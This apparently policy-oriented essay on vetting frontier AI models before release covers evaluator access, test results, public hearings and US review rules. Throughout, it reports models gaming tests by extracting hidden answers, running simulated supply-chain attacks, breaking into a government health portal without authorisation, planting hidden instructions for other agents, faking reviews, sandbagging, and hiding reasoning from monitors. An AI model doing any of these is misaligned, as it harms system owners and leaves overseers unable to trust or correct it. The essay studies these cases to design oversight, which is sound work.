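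METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is an unusually clear example of the terms an outside evaluator works under. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Both sides understood informally that the approval requirement was meant to protect secrets, and METR (2026) didn't change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

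Other evaluators had less access. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer to invite it back, which gives it a reason to be tactful.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). The case for embedding evaluators is strong. METR says that training may teach a model to evade a company's monitors instead of behaving better, and that an ordinary test before release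 doesn't show which has happened. An embedded evaluator could read the monitoring alerts and incident records. At OpenAI, an evaluator might have seen the agents' attempts to reach the internet in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

An evaluator who works inside the company may not be independent. Someone who works beside the same engineers for two years may come to share their view of what counts as a minor incident. The contract should therefore specify who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator, and whom the evaluator may warn without the company's permission.

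Government testers often depend on developers for access to models, though not for money. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It had limited time with Astra and couldn't finish testing whether the model could escape monitoring during long tasks. In some long hacking tests, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. Open-weight models are easier to access, since officials can download them. In July, UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a joint assessment of one such model, Kimi K3.

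New York has gone furthest in testing models without the developers' cooperation. Its new state programme involves more than 80 scientists, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) notes that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. They can therefore check a company's claims but not examine an unreleased model. Some American proposals would instead have governments license private verifiers.

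### What the tests found and missed

METR tried to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. This should have produced one number, but the model kept cheating. In one task, it used code hidden in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

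METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. It was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's normal rule, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but so little data remained on long tasks that the plausible range was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

The three ways of counting measure slightly different things. Treating cheating as failure measures how well the model does the assigned work honestly. Treating it as success comes closer to measuring what the model can achieve by any means, which matters more to someone worried about hacking. But finding the answer key isn't the same as being able to do the task. A reviewer who received only one of the numbers could be badly misled.

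METR, an independent evaluator, still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

Sol's cheating rate was the highest METR had detected in any public model tested with the same tools, but UK AISI found that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. Asking the models whether they had cheated didn't reliably reveal it, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Testers therefore have to read each step the model took and can't rely on the score.

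In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that block hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the systems that the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. Sol took two actions that UK AISI hadn't authorised, but the programmer Willison notes on his blog that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the incidents. In one case, an agent submitted a contribution to a software project with hidden instructions for other AI systems, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it.

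Willison found this behaviour unsurprising, given the internet access and the missing filters. He has a point about the precautions, but the incident also revealed something the test wasn't designed to find. UK AISI then developed a safer test of the same behaviour. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it couldn't harm anyone.

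Astra sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive the developers, sometimes making honest contributions first to win their trust. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra carried out such an attack in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often asked for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

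UK AISI published its own account on September 28, more than three weeks after the release, and reported that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports, Astra attacked in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The 12% in the system card may come from a different set-up, so the higher rate for Astra doesn't show that it got worse during September.

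OpenAI's tests had produced the opposite result. The company gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target that they weren't supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' work, its monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

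Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI designed its planted target after the Hugging Face break-in, and although it didn't train Astra on copies of that test, it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. UK AISI's test offered a different temptation. Astra is also the better hacker, so it may have completed attacks that Sol would have failed to complete. Either way, OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was "better aligned than the last model" was too broad, and a reviewer who relied on OpenAI's tests alone would have missed the exception.

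### When a model recognises the test

Testing relies on a model behaving in use roughly as it did in the test. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in use, much as some drivers slow down only for speed cameras.

Suppose the model recognises a fraction *a* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate *u* whenever it thinks the situation is real. The testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − *a*) × *u*. If the model recognises half the tests, the true rate is double the measured one. If it recognises nine in ten, the true rate is ten times the measured one, and if it recognises them all, the testers will see perfect behaviour whatever *u* is.

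In 50.6% of its runs with Astra reasoning at full length, Apollo found signs in the written reasoning that the model recognised it was being tested. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo considered such low rates weak evidence about the model, because Astra recognised the tests so often and there had been so little time to test it.

Apollo's caution is sensible because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. UK AISI found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve ones that would take a person 3.6 minutes. Astra was also much better than Sol at controlling what appeared in its reasoning when told to. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, the model was able to.

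Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's network was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. It may have attacked only because it believed nobody could be hurt. But that possibility isn't very reassuring, because in earlier incidents models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

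One response is to make tests more realistic, as OpenAI tried to do by replaying its employees' tasks. A second model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Leaving out the tasks where either Astra or Sol showed such awareness barely changed the comparison between them. But hiding a test is hard. In another experiment, an agent inside one of UK AISI's isolated test environments worked out the organisation's name and inferred who was operating it.

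Testers can also try harder to draw out a model's full ability by undoing its training to refuse and giving it better tools and more time. This helps more with finding out what the model can do than with predicting how it will behave, since a version with different training may behave differently.

Staged release is another way to avoid the problem, because the first customers use the model for real work. If the developer starts with a few hundred organisations and monitors the model closely, it can compare the model's behaviour with the test results before millions of people have access. This would catch common failures, but it would be less likely to catch a failure that appears only in rare circumstances, or a misuse that the first, carefully chosen customers would never attempt.

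Developers have to rely on monitoring for the rest, and monitoring is getting harder. In simulated coding work, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems. A specialised monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt, but the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes gave an attempt too low a priority to alert the security team. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's and says it won't accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds other ways to show that a model will behave well.

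In June, METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaved much less in OpenAI's tests and was harder to monitor. A reviewer can't treat cleaner results like these as straightforwardly good news, although Astra may simply be better behaved, and OpenAI has evidence that it is.

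### What a file can establish before release

A developer's file can prove that a model has a dangerous ability. Once Astra had broken into the browser, no further test could show that it lacked the ability to do so. A file can also show that the safeguards stop known attacks, that monitoring is running and that someone has the authority to withdraw the model. An outsider can check all of this before release, given enough access.

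Showing that something won't happen is much harder. If testers see no failures in 500 independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of runs. If a model carries out a million tasks a day, a 0.6% rate would mean 6,000 failures a day. OpenAI's replay was far larger, and its monitor found no case in the most serious category, where an action forms part of a wider harmful plan. By the same rule, the true rate could still be as high as 55 in a million tasks, even if the monitor misses nothing and customers use the model just as OpenAI's employees do.

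Customers will connect the model to tools that nobody tested, write unclear instructions, share jailbreaks and run many agents at once. OpenAI had noticed that agents working for the same user communicated with one another, but none of the measurements in the system card showed how often.

The developer should therefore include forecasts in the file, such as how often it expects the monitor to flag serious misbehaviour in the first month, and state what rate would make it restrict the model. After release, someone with access to the monitoring records can compare the forecasts with what happened, as the Agency does at the mine.

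## What public hearings can and cannot settle before an activity begins

The file gives a reviewer the developer's own account. At a public hearing, other people can question that account, and witnesses often testify under oath.

Suppose the copper company's hydrologist forecasts in writing that the waste dam will survive any likely flood. At a hearing, an expert working for the fishermen can ask which flood records she used and whether she left out the wettest year. Her answers go into a public record, and whoever monitors the mine later can hold the company to them. A hearing may also give the fishermen standing, a recognised right to take part in the case. The deciding official must explain the decision in light of the testimony. If the official ignores testimony that the forecast left out the wettest year, a court may be able to send the decision back.

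Few hearings provide all of this.

| Form | Who may speak | What the public can see | What binds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a US environmental impact statement | Anyone, mostly in writing | Draft and final statements, with the agency's responses | The duty to consider the effects, whatever the agency then decides |
| Canadian review panel | The company, experts, Indigenous peoples and the public | The studies, the testimony and the panel's report | Conditions that the government attaches to an approval |
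| US nuclear licensing hearing | The applicant, the regulator's staff and people the licence could affect | The application and evidence, apart from protected material | The licence and its conditions |
| Sizewell B inquiry in Britain | The electricity company, objectors and the public | The testimony and the inspector's report | The minister's decision, which could differ from the inspector's advice |
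| US drug advisory committee | Outside experts, the company and, briefly, the public | Briefing papers, the discussion and any vote | The agency's decision, which could differ from the vote |

### From comment to cross-examination

American nuclear hearings have traditionally come closest to a trial. An opponent has to identify a specific dispute with the application, such as an error in the earthquake calculations. A general objection to nuclear power isn't enough. A licensing board, usually with both legal and technical members, hears evidence on the dispute and rules on it. The same approach would suit AI. An objector might argue, for example, that no test in the file supports the claim that banning accounts stops persistent misuse.

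The Sizewell B inquiry shows how long an open-ended hearing can take. The state electricity company wanted to build a reactor on the Suffolk coast, of a type new to British power stations. The inquiry opened in January 1983 and sat for 340 days, ending in March 1985. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended approval in a report published in January 1987, and the government agreed two months later. The inquiry still served a purpose, because it gave objectors a rare chance to question the company's economics and safety case in public. It didn't have to choose a supervisor, because the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate already licensed and inspected British reactors.

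The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a much quicker form of hearing, in which a committee of outside experts discusses a drug in public, often for a single day, and usually votes. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that between 2008 and 2015 it departed from 22% of its committees' recommendations, and about three-quarters of those decisions were stricter than the committee had recommended. In the best-known recent departure, the FDA was more lenient than its committee. In November 2020 the committee considered whether one trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the next year on a different basis and required another trial.

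An advisory vote can still be useful when the agency overrules it. The public learns that the experts disagreed with the agency and can ask the agency for its reasons. For AI, this would improve on a release decision in which the developer's safety staff may have objected without anyone outside the company knowing.

### The ski resort and the railway

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the effects of major projects that they build, fund or approve. When the effects could be significant, the agency publishes a draft impact statement and invites comments. Early statements typically ran to fewer than ten pages, according to historians cited in *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025). The Act doesn't say that citizens can sue, but a federal appeals court later ruled that people could challenge an arbitrary review under a more general law,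 the Administrative Procedure Act, so agencies had to write for judges as well as the public.

Two Supreme Court cases show how far that protection goes. In the first, a company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an unspoiled mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service studied the plan and recommended a resort with 16 lifts, for up to 8,200 skiers at a time. The state's game department commented that the local deer herd, which it put at more than 30,000 animals, could shrink by over half. The Forest Service estimated that the herd would shrink by up to 15%, but it included the state's view in the final study, so the comment process put a serious disagreement between experts on the record.

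Most of the damage would come from new houses and traffic outside the forest. Wood stoves would pollute the valley's air, and building would take over land that the deer used in winter. The Forest Service had no authority over either, but the county did, so the study recommended that the county limit stoves and change its zoning.

Opponents of a ski resort argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for preventing the damage before it issued a permit. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The National Environmental Policy Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions, so the agency could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer. The agency also did not need any assurance that the county would act.

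The study had therefore identified who could protect the valley and given them timely warning, but it did not oblige them to act. The regional forester went further by making the permit depend on an agreement between the Forest Service, the state and the county on protective measures. An official who can withhold a permit can sometimes obtain a promise from a body he can't command, but the promise may be weak. The appeals court thought this agreement gave no assurance that anyone would carry out its vague aims.

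The second case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal railway board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote a statement of over 3,600 pages. It approved the line in December 2021. Objectors complained that the board hadn't fully analysed the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court agreed and struck down the approval.

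The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) reversed that ruling. The Court held that the board didn't have to study drilling and refining, because they were separate projects that other agencies regulated. Judges must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study. Even if a statement is flawed, a court needn't cancel the approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have decided differently with a better one. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that three of the eight justices reached the same result on a narrower ground. They reasoned that the board couldn't lawfully reject a railway because of what its trains would carry, so it didn't need to study the oil's consequences.

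Lower courts have followed the ruling closely. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 decisions published after the ruling and put the agencies' success rate at 92%. The sample is small, but Mondaq's *One Year After Seven County*, a law firm's review of dozens of decisions, found the same deference to agencies.

A legislature that copied NEPA for AI would have to decide how far a review extends beyond the release itself. Most of the harm from a released model would come through other people, such as a customer who connects it to a hospital's records or a criminal who uses it to write malware. A reviewer who drew the line where the railway board did might study the release and leave out every product built on the model. That limit would be a reasonable way to keep a railway study short, but it would defeat much of the purpose of an AI review. The law would have to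 require reviewers to consider foreseeable uses and misuses, even when someone else regulates them.

It would also have to say who can sue and what a judge can do. The U.S. Supreme Court complained that fear of lawsuits had made agencies write ever longer statements, and that some opponents used NEPA only to delay projects. Construction of the railway still hadn't begun when the Court ruled, more than three years after the board approved it. Congress had already tried to limit the paperwork in 2023 by capping most statements at 150 pages and two years. Since 2025 agencies have had more freedom to set their own procedures, because the White House's environmental council withdrew its government-wide rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* notes that people can usually challenge the new procedures in court too.

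### When testimony becomes a duty

The effect of testimony at a public hearing depends partly on the powers legislators have given the body that hears it. If a Canadian panel hears that blasting at a copper mine would kill spawning salmon, its advice can become an enforceable condition of approval. Equally convincing testimony about wood stoves in Washington State led only to a recommendation, because the Forest Service couldn't regulate the county's houses.

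A hearing can expose a gap in supervision, but filling the gap takes legal power. The official in charge may already have enough. A licensing agency could refuse to approve an AI model until the developer agreed to give a named supervisor its monitoring records. But the agency couldn't use that decision to make a hospital regulator inspect every hospital that used the model, unless a law allowed it to give that regulator orders.

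Promises made at a hearing have some value even without a statute. A company that breaks one will find it harder to persuade customers and legislators next time, and it can't easily claim that it never understood the problem. But the people who heard the promise can't order the company to keep it. Two hearings in October 2026 illustrate this, although both took place after AI agents had broken into other people's systems.

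### The Medicare hearing in Sydney

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI gave a model the ordinary research task of finding out how much the government spent on medicines for skin diseases in parts of the Australian state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, a Portuguese report, the model had trouble getting the data and, without authorisation, entered non-public parts of a government system, ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files there.

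The system was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached medical records or information about individual patients. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the model got in on June 18, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the company told the government on September 10 by emailing a publicly available address.

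On October 6 a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney, after Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and gave fairly specific answers. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. He said the company had written to the agency's technical staff and not to a minister because his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter, which he accepted was "not good enough".

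Those answers showed that the government hadn't detected the intrusion and depended on the company to report it. The company had no agreed contact to report to and had been working out its own standard for when to report.

Kwon then committed OpenAI to notifying victims immediately, even with incomplete information, and to searching its agents' test records back to November 2025 for other breaches. He said the company now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he claimed this had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is some evidence that the new practice works, although it is the company's own account of one case.

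None of this created a duty to report future breaches. The government was still considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government had also set up a taskforce and was examining whether the breach had broken existing law. Anthropic told the same committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of records and found no similar Australian cases. The committee could question that answer, but verifying it would require access to the records.

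### The New York hearing

The New York City Council had held a much broader hearing the day before. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, an archive run by the civic technology group BetaNYC, lists 106 speakers over about ten hours. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Council wanted to examine the risks of AI as it drafted legislation. The witnesses included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and former employees who believed the laboratories were being reckless.

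Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that, according to New York City Council speaker Julie Menin, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend the Council's hearing only after it threatened to subpoena them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend despite a subpoena, and the city was pursuing legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). A company that needed the Council's permission to release its model would have had a much stronger reason to attend.

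Menin asked each company to estimate the probability of a worst-case catastrophe. Boston 25 News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know whether it was 1%, 10% or 20% and didn't think it mattered, since none of these would be acceptable. Menin called the answer flippant.

American environmental regulators once required agencies to write a "worst case analysis" when important information was missing. They dropped the requirement in 1986, after critics pointed out that anyone can imagine a worse case by adding another misfortune. Under the replacement rule, agencies had to summarise the credible evidence on foreseeable harms, including unlikely but very severe ones, and assess those harms by generally accepted methods. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the change in a case about a ski resort.

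Dwyer also said that developers shouldn't train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. This was more useful than a percentage would have been, because it leads to precise questions, such as who judges whether the case is strong enough, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the case for the model it is training now. At a hearing on a particular model, the developer would have to produce that case or admit that it didn't have one.

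Menin also asked about legal liability when a model causes death or serious financial harm, and didn't get a direct answer. Google's Alice Friend said that whatever is illegal without AI is still illegal with it. That may be true, but it leaves open whether the developer, the business using the model or the person who typed the request would be liable.

The Council was considering bills that could turn some of these questions into legal duties. One proposal would require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and another would give whistleblowers a share of fines. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* (2026) also describes a right to sue and a requirement that people be able to shut a system down. A city can pass such rules for what happens within its borders, but it has much less power over a model that a company trains in another state.

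Sydney produced the more precise answers, probably because the committee could ask about a known event with dates and a victim. A hearing before release has no such event, so a committee would need to draw its questions from the developer's file and from incidents involving earlier models.

### A hearing on a model release

If a law let an agency refuse a release or attach conditions to it, a hearing could work as follows. The days are illustrative, and counting would start only when the file was complete.

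| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agency publishes the developer's file with dangerous details removed |
| 7 | The parties submit specific disputes, and the presiding officer chooses up to ten |
| 14–15 | Public session |
| 16–18 | Closed session |
| 24 | The parties receive draft findings and can correct errors |
| 30 | The agency decides and publishes its reasons |

The parties to the hearing would include the developer, represented by someone with the authority to withdraw the model. Government and outside testers would give evidence, and no confidentiality agreement could prevent them from answering the agency's questions. The law would have to guarantee this, as METR's agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol shows, since it gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's report. Operators of systems that the model could damage, such as hospitals and banks, would also take part. So would a public advocate,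 a lawyer with a small technical staff whose job is to question the evidence on behalf of people who aren't there.

The body that would supervise the model after release should also testify about whether it has enough staff, access to the monitoring records, and the power to order the developer to restrict the model at any hour. If it lacks any of these, everyone should learn that while the agency can still refuse the release.

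The public session could cover more than developers might expect. Details of a browser attack or a laboratory procedure have to stay secret, but the identity of the person who reads the alarms usually doesn't. Much of the evidence about models' behaviour could also be public. The presiding officer could have questioned the testers from OpenAI and UK AISI together about why their results for Astra were so different. Before customers received the model, the developer would then have had to defend its claim that Astra was "better aligned".

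The closed session would deal with working attacks, methods of defeating the safeguards and the security of the model's weights. The public advocate and some technical experts would need security clearance to attend. British courts use lawyers called special advocates to represent people who can't see the secret evidence in their cases. Once special advocates have read the evidence, they normally can't discuss it with the client. This is a serious handicap if only the client knows that an alibi is true. It would matter less at an AI hearing, where the advocate represents the public and mainly needs good engineers.

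Closed sessions can also protect a company from embarrassment. The developer should therefore have to show what specific harm disclosing each item would cause, and the advocate should be able to dispute this. Canadian panels apply a similar test, hearing a witness in private only if publicity would cause specific harm.

The written findings would record which disputes the evidence resolved and which it didn't. They would also list each duty that applies after release, the person or body that holds it, and the law that gives them the power. For Astra, one entry might concern the customers who get Daybreak Blue, the setting with fewer restrictions on hacking. It would name who checks that these customers really defend computer systems, and who supervises those checks. The entry should read "nobody" if no law gives anyone outside OpenAI that job.

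The agency would then have to respond to each answer of "nobody". It could refuse the release, limit it to fewer customers, or approve it on condition that the developer accept an outside inspector. It could also ask another body to sign an agreement, as the forester did, but it should record that such an agreement may not be enforceable. The findings would also need to refer to a published standard, which rules out the White House's unpublished framework.

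### Delay, influence and absent victims

A 30-day hearing is short compared with the Sizewell inquiry, but long for a company that releases a model every few months. Some delays would do harm, for instance when the new model fixes a dangerous flaw in the old one. The full hearing should apply only to models that meet the trigger for review and to changes that could invalidate earlier findings. A company could release an urgent safety fix first and have a hearing afterwards if necessary. Lawsuits need a timetable too, because they could extend a one-month delay to three years.

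A fast hearing also favours people who are already organised. The developer would arrive with lawyers and the engineers who built the model, while a patients' group might have a week to read hundreds of pages. Rivals might pay for objections to delay a competitor or learn its methods. Other industries would raise legitimate concerns of their own, as music companies did about copyright at the Sydney hearings on AI in general. Limiting a release hearing to specific disputes would keep most of this out, and the rules could require witnesses to declare who pays them. Rivals could submit evidence without getting access to the closed file. The government could fund the public advocate by charging developers a fee, so long as they had no say in choosing the advocate.

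The hardest people to include in a hearing are those who don't know they could be affected. The agency that runs Medicare's computers would have had no reason to attend a hearing about an OpenAI model in the spring of 2026, and it could not have learned from any public notice that a question about skin medicines might lead to a break-in. A public advocate could have asked the general question of what happens when an agent can't get the data it is looking for. The hearing would also have had to cover training and testing, because the break-in happened before any release.

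Australia would also have had no right to speak at an American hearing. The law could let foreign governments and their testing institutes submit evidence, but those governments would still have no vote on the release. It could also require the developer to name a contact for each country where its agents can reach the internet.

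## Who decides on a release in the United States today

In the United States, the developer normally decides whether and when to release a model. California requires large developers to publish reports but not to get permission before a release. Bills in Congress that would let someone refuse a release have not become law.

OpenAI decided in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and could reverse its decision without asking anyone, though a government reviewer might well have shelved the model too. Shelving a public release also doesn't commit a company to stop using the model internally.

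In June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary review. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw a model it had already released.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it is about protecting government computers and other important systems from hackers. Section 3 covers frontier models, and hacking ability is its only measure of them.

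Under section 3, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides this based on classified tests. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that people who defend critical infrastructure can use the model early.

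The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a dozen banks on October 1 and to the public on November 15. The government could have the model from September 1. The order provides for no further review in the six weeks after October 1, even if the developer changes the filters or the banks discover something alarming. It also doesn't specify how the 30 days would work for a developer that released a model directly to the public. Since 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still be taking part.

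The order gives nobody the power to stop a release if the tests go badly. Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model.

The order divides the work among many offices:

| Task | Who leads | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Write the classified tests, set the threshold and design the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA (for the Department of War) and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency (for Homeland Security) | The National Cyber Director (for the White House Chief of Staff), the president's science and technology adviser, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (for the Commerce Department) |
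| Designate a covered model | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, CISA's director and others at the Department of War |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the federal government | The order doesn't specify |
| Supervise the model after release | Nobody | Nobody |

The closest thing to a continuing duty is running a Treasury-led clearinghouse that coordinates finding and repairing software flaws. It monitors the software that a model might attack, but no office is responsible for monitoring the model itself. The order doesn't mention CAISI, the government's specialist AI testing centre, by name. CAISI is part of NIST, which the leading agencies only have to consult.

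Giving the NSA the main decision makes some sense, because few civilian officials know as much about hacking or can see the relevant intelligence. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not be able to tell in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, and that the public doesn't get to comment on them as it usually would on a federal standard. A foreign developer might also hesitate to give its best model to an American spy agency.

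The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. The review could miss dangerous models if a major developer didn't take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if the testing time was too short.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but wouldn't describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft by then, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those three companies and Meta hadn't yet seen the details. White House staff went through the framework with selected companies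 on August 4.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Read broadly, "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which would go further than the order. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Various administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

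The framework leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. That is true of a voluntary scheme, which another source said depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". But it doesn't explain why the framework should also exempt an American company that is about to publish its weights.

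In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished on October 13 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and there was no sign of it by early December.

The NSA has good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret. If it published them, attackers would learn which techniques it worries about, and a developer could train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on those tasks. Companies that lend the government an unreleased model also need to know that their trade secrets are safe.

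The order classifies only the testing process and doesn't require the voluntary framework to be secret. Officials could keep the tests secret and still publish who conducts the review, how long each stage takes, what happens when the testers and the developer disagree, and how a company qualifies as a trusted partner. The coalition argues that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories, because the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. A start-up therefore has to decide whether to join a scheme it hasn't read. Customers also can't tell what it means when a developer announces that its model went through the government's review.

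### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in-house and outside testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

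Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21pm on Friday, June 12. The department told the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

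Anthropic spent the next two weeks in negotiations while it trained a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

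The US government attached terms when it lifted the restrictions, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described in a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. These terms resemble the conditions on a mining permit, except that the parties settled them in private after the activity had begun.

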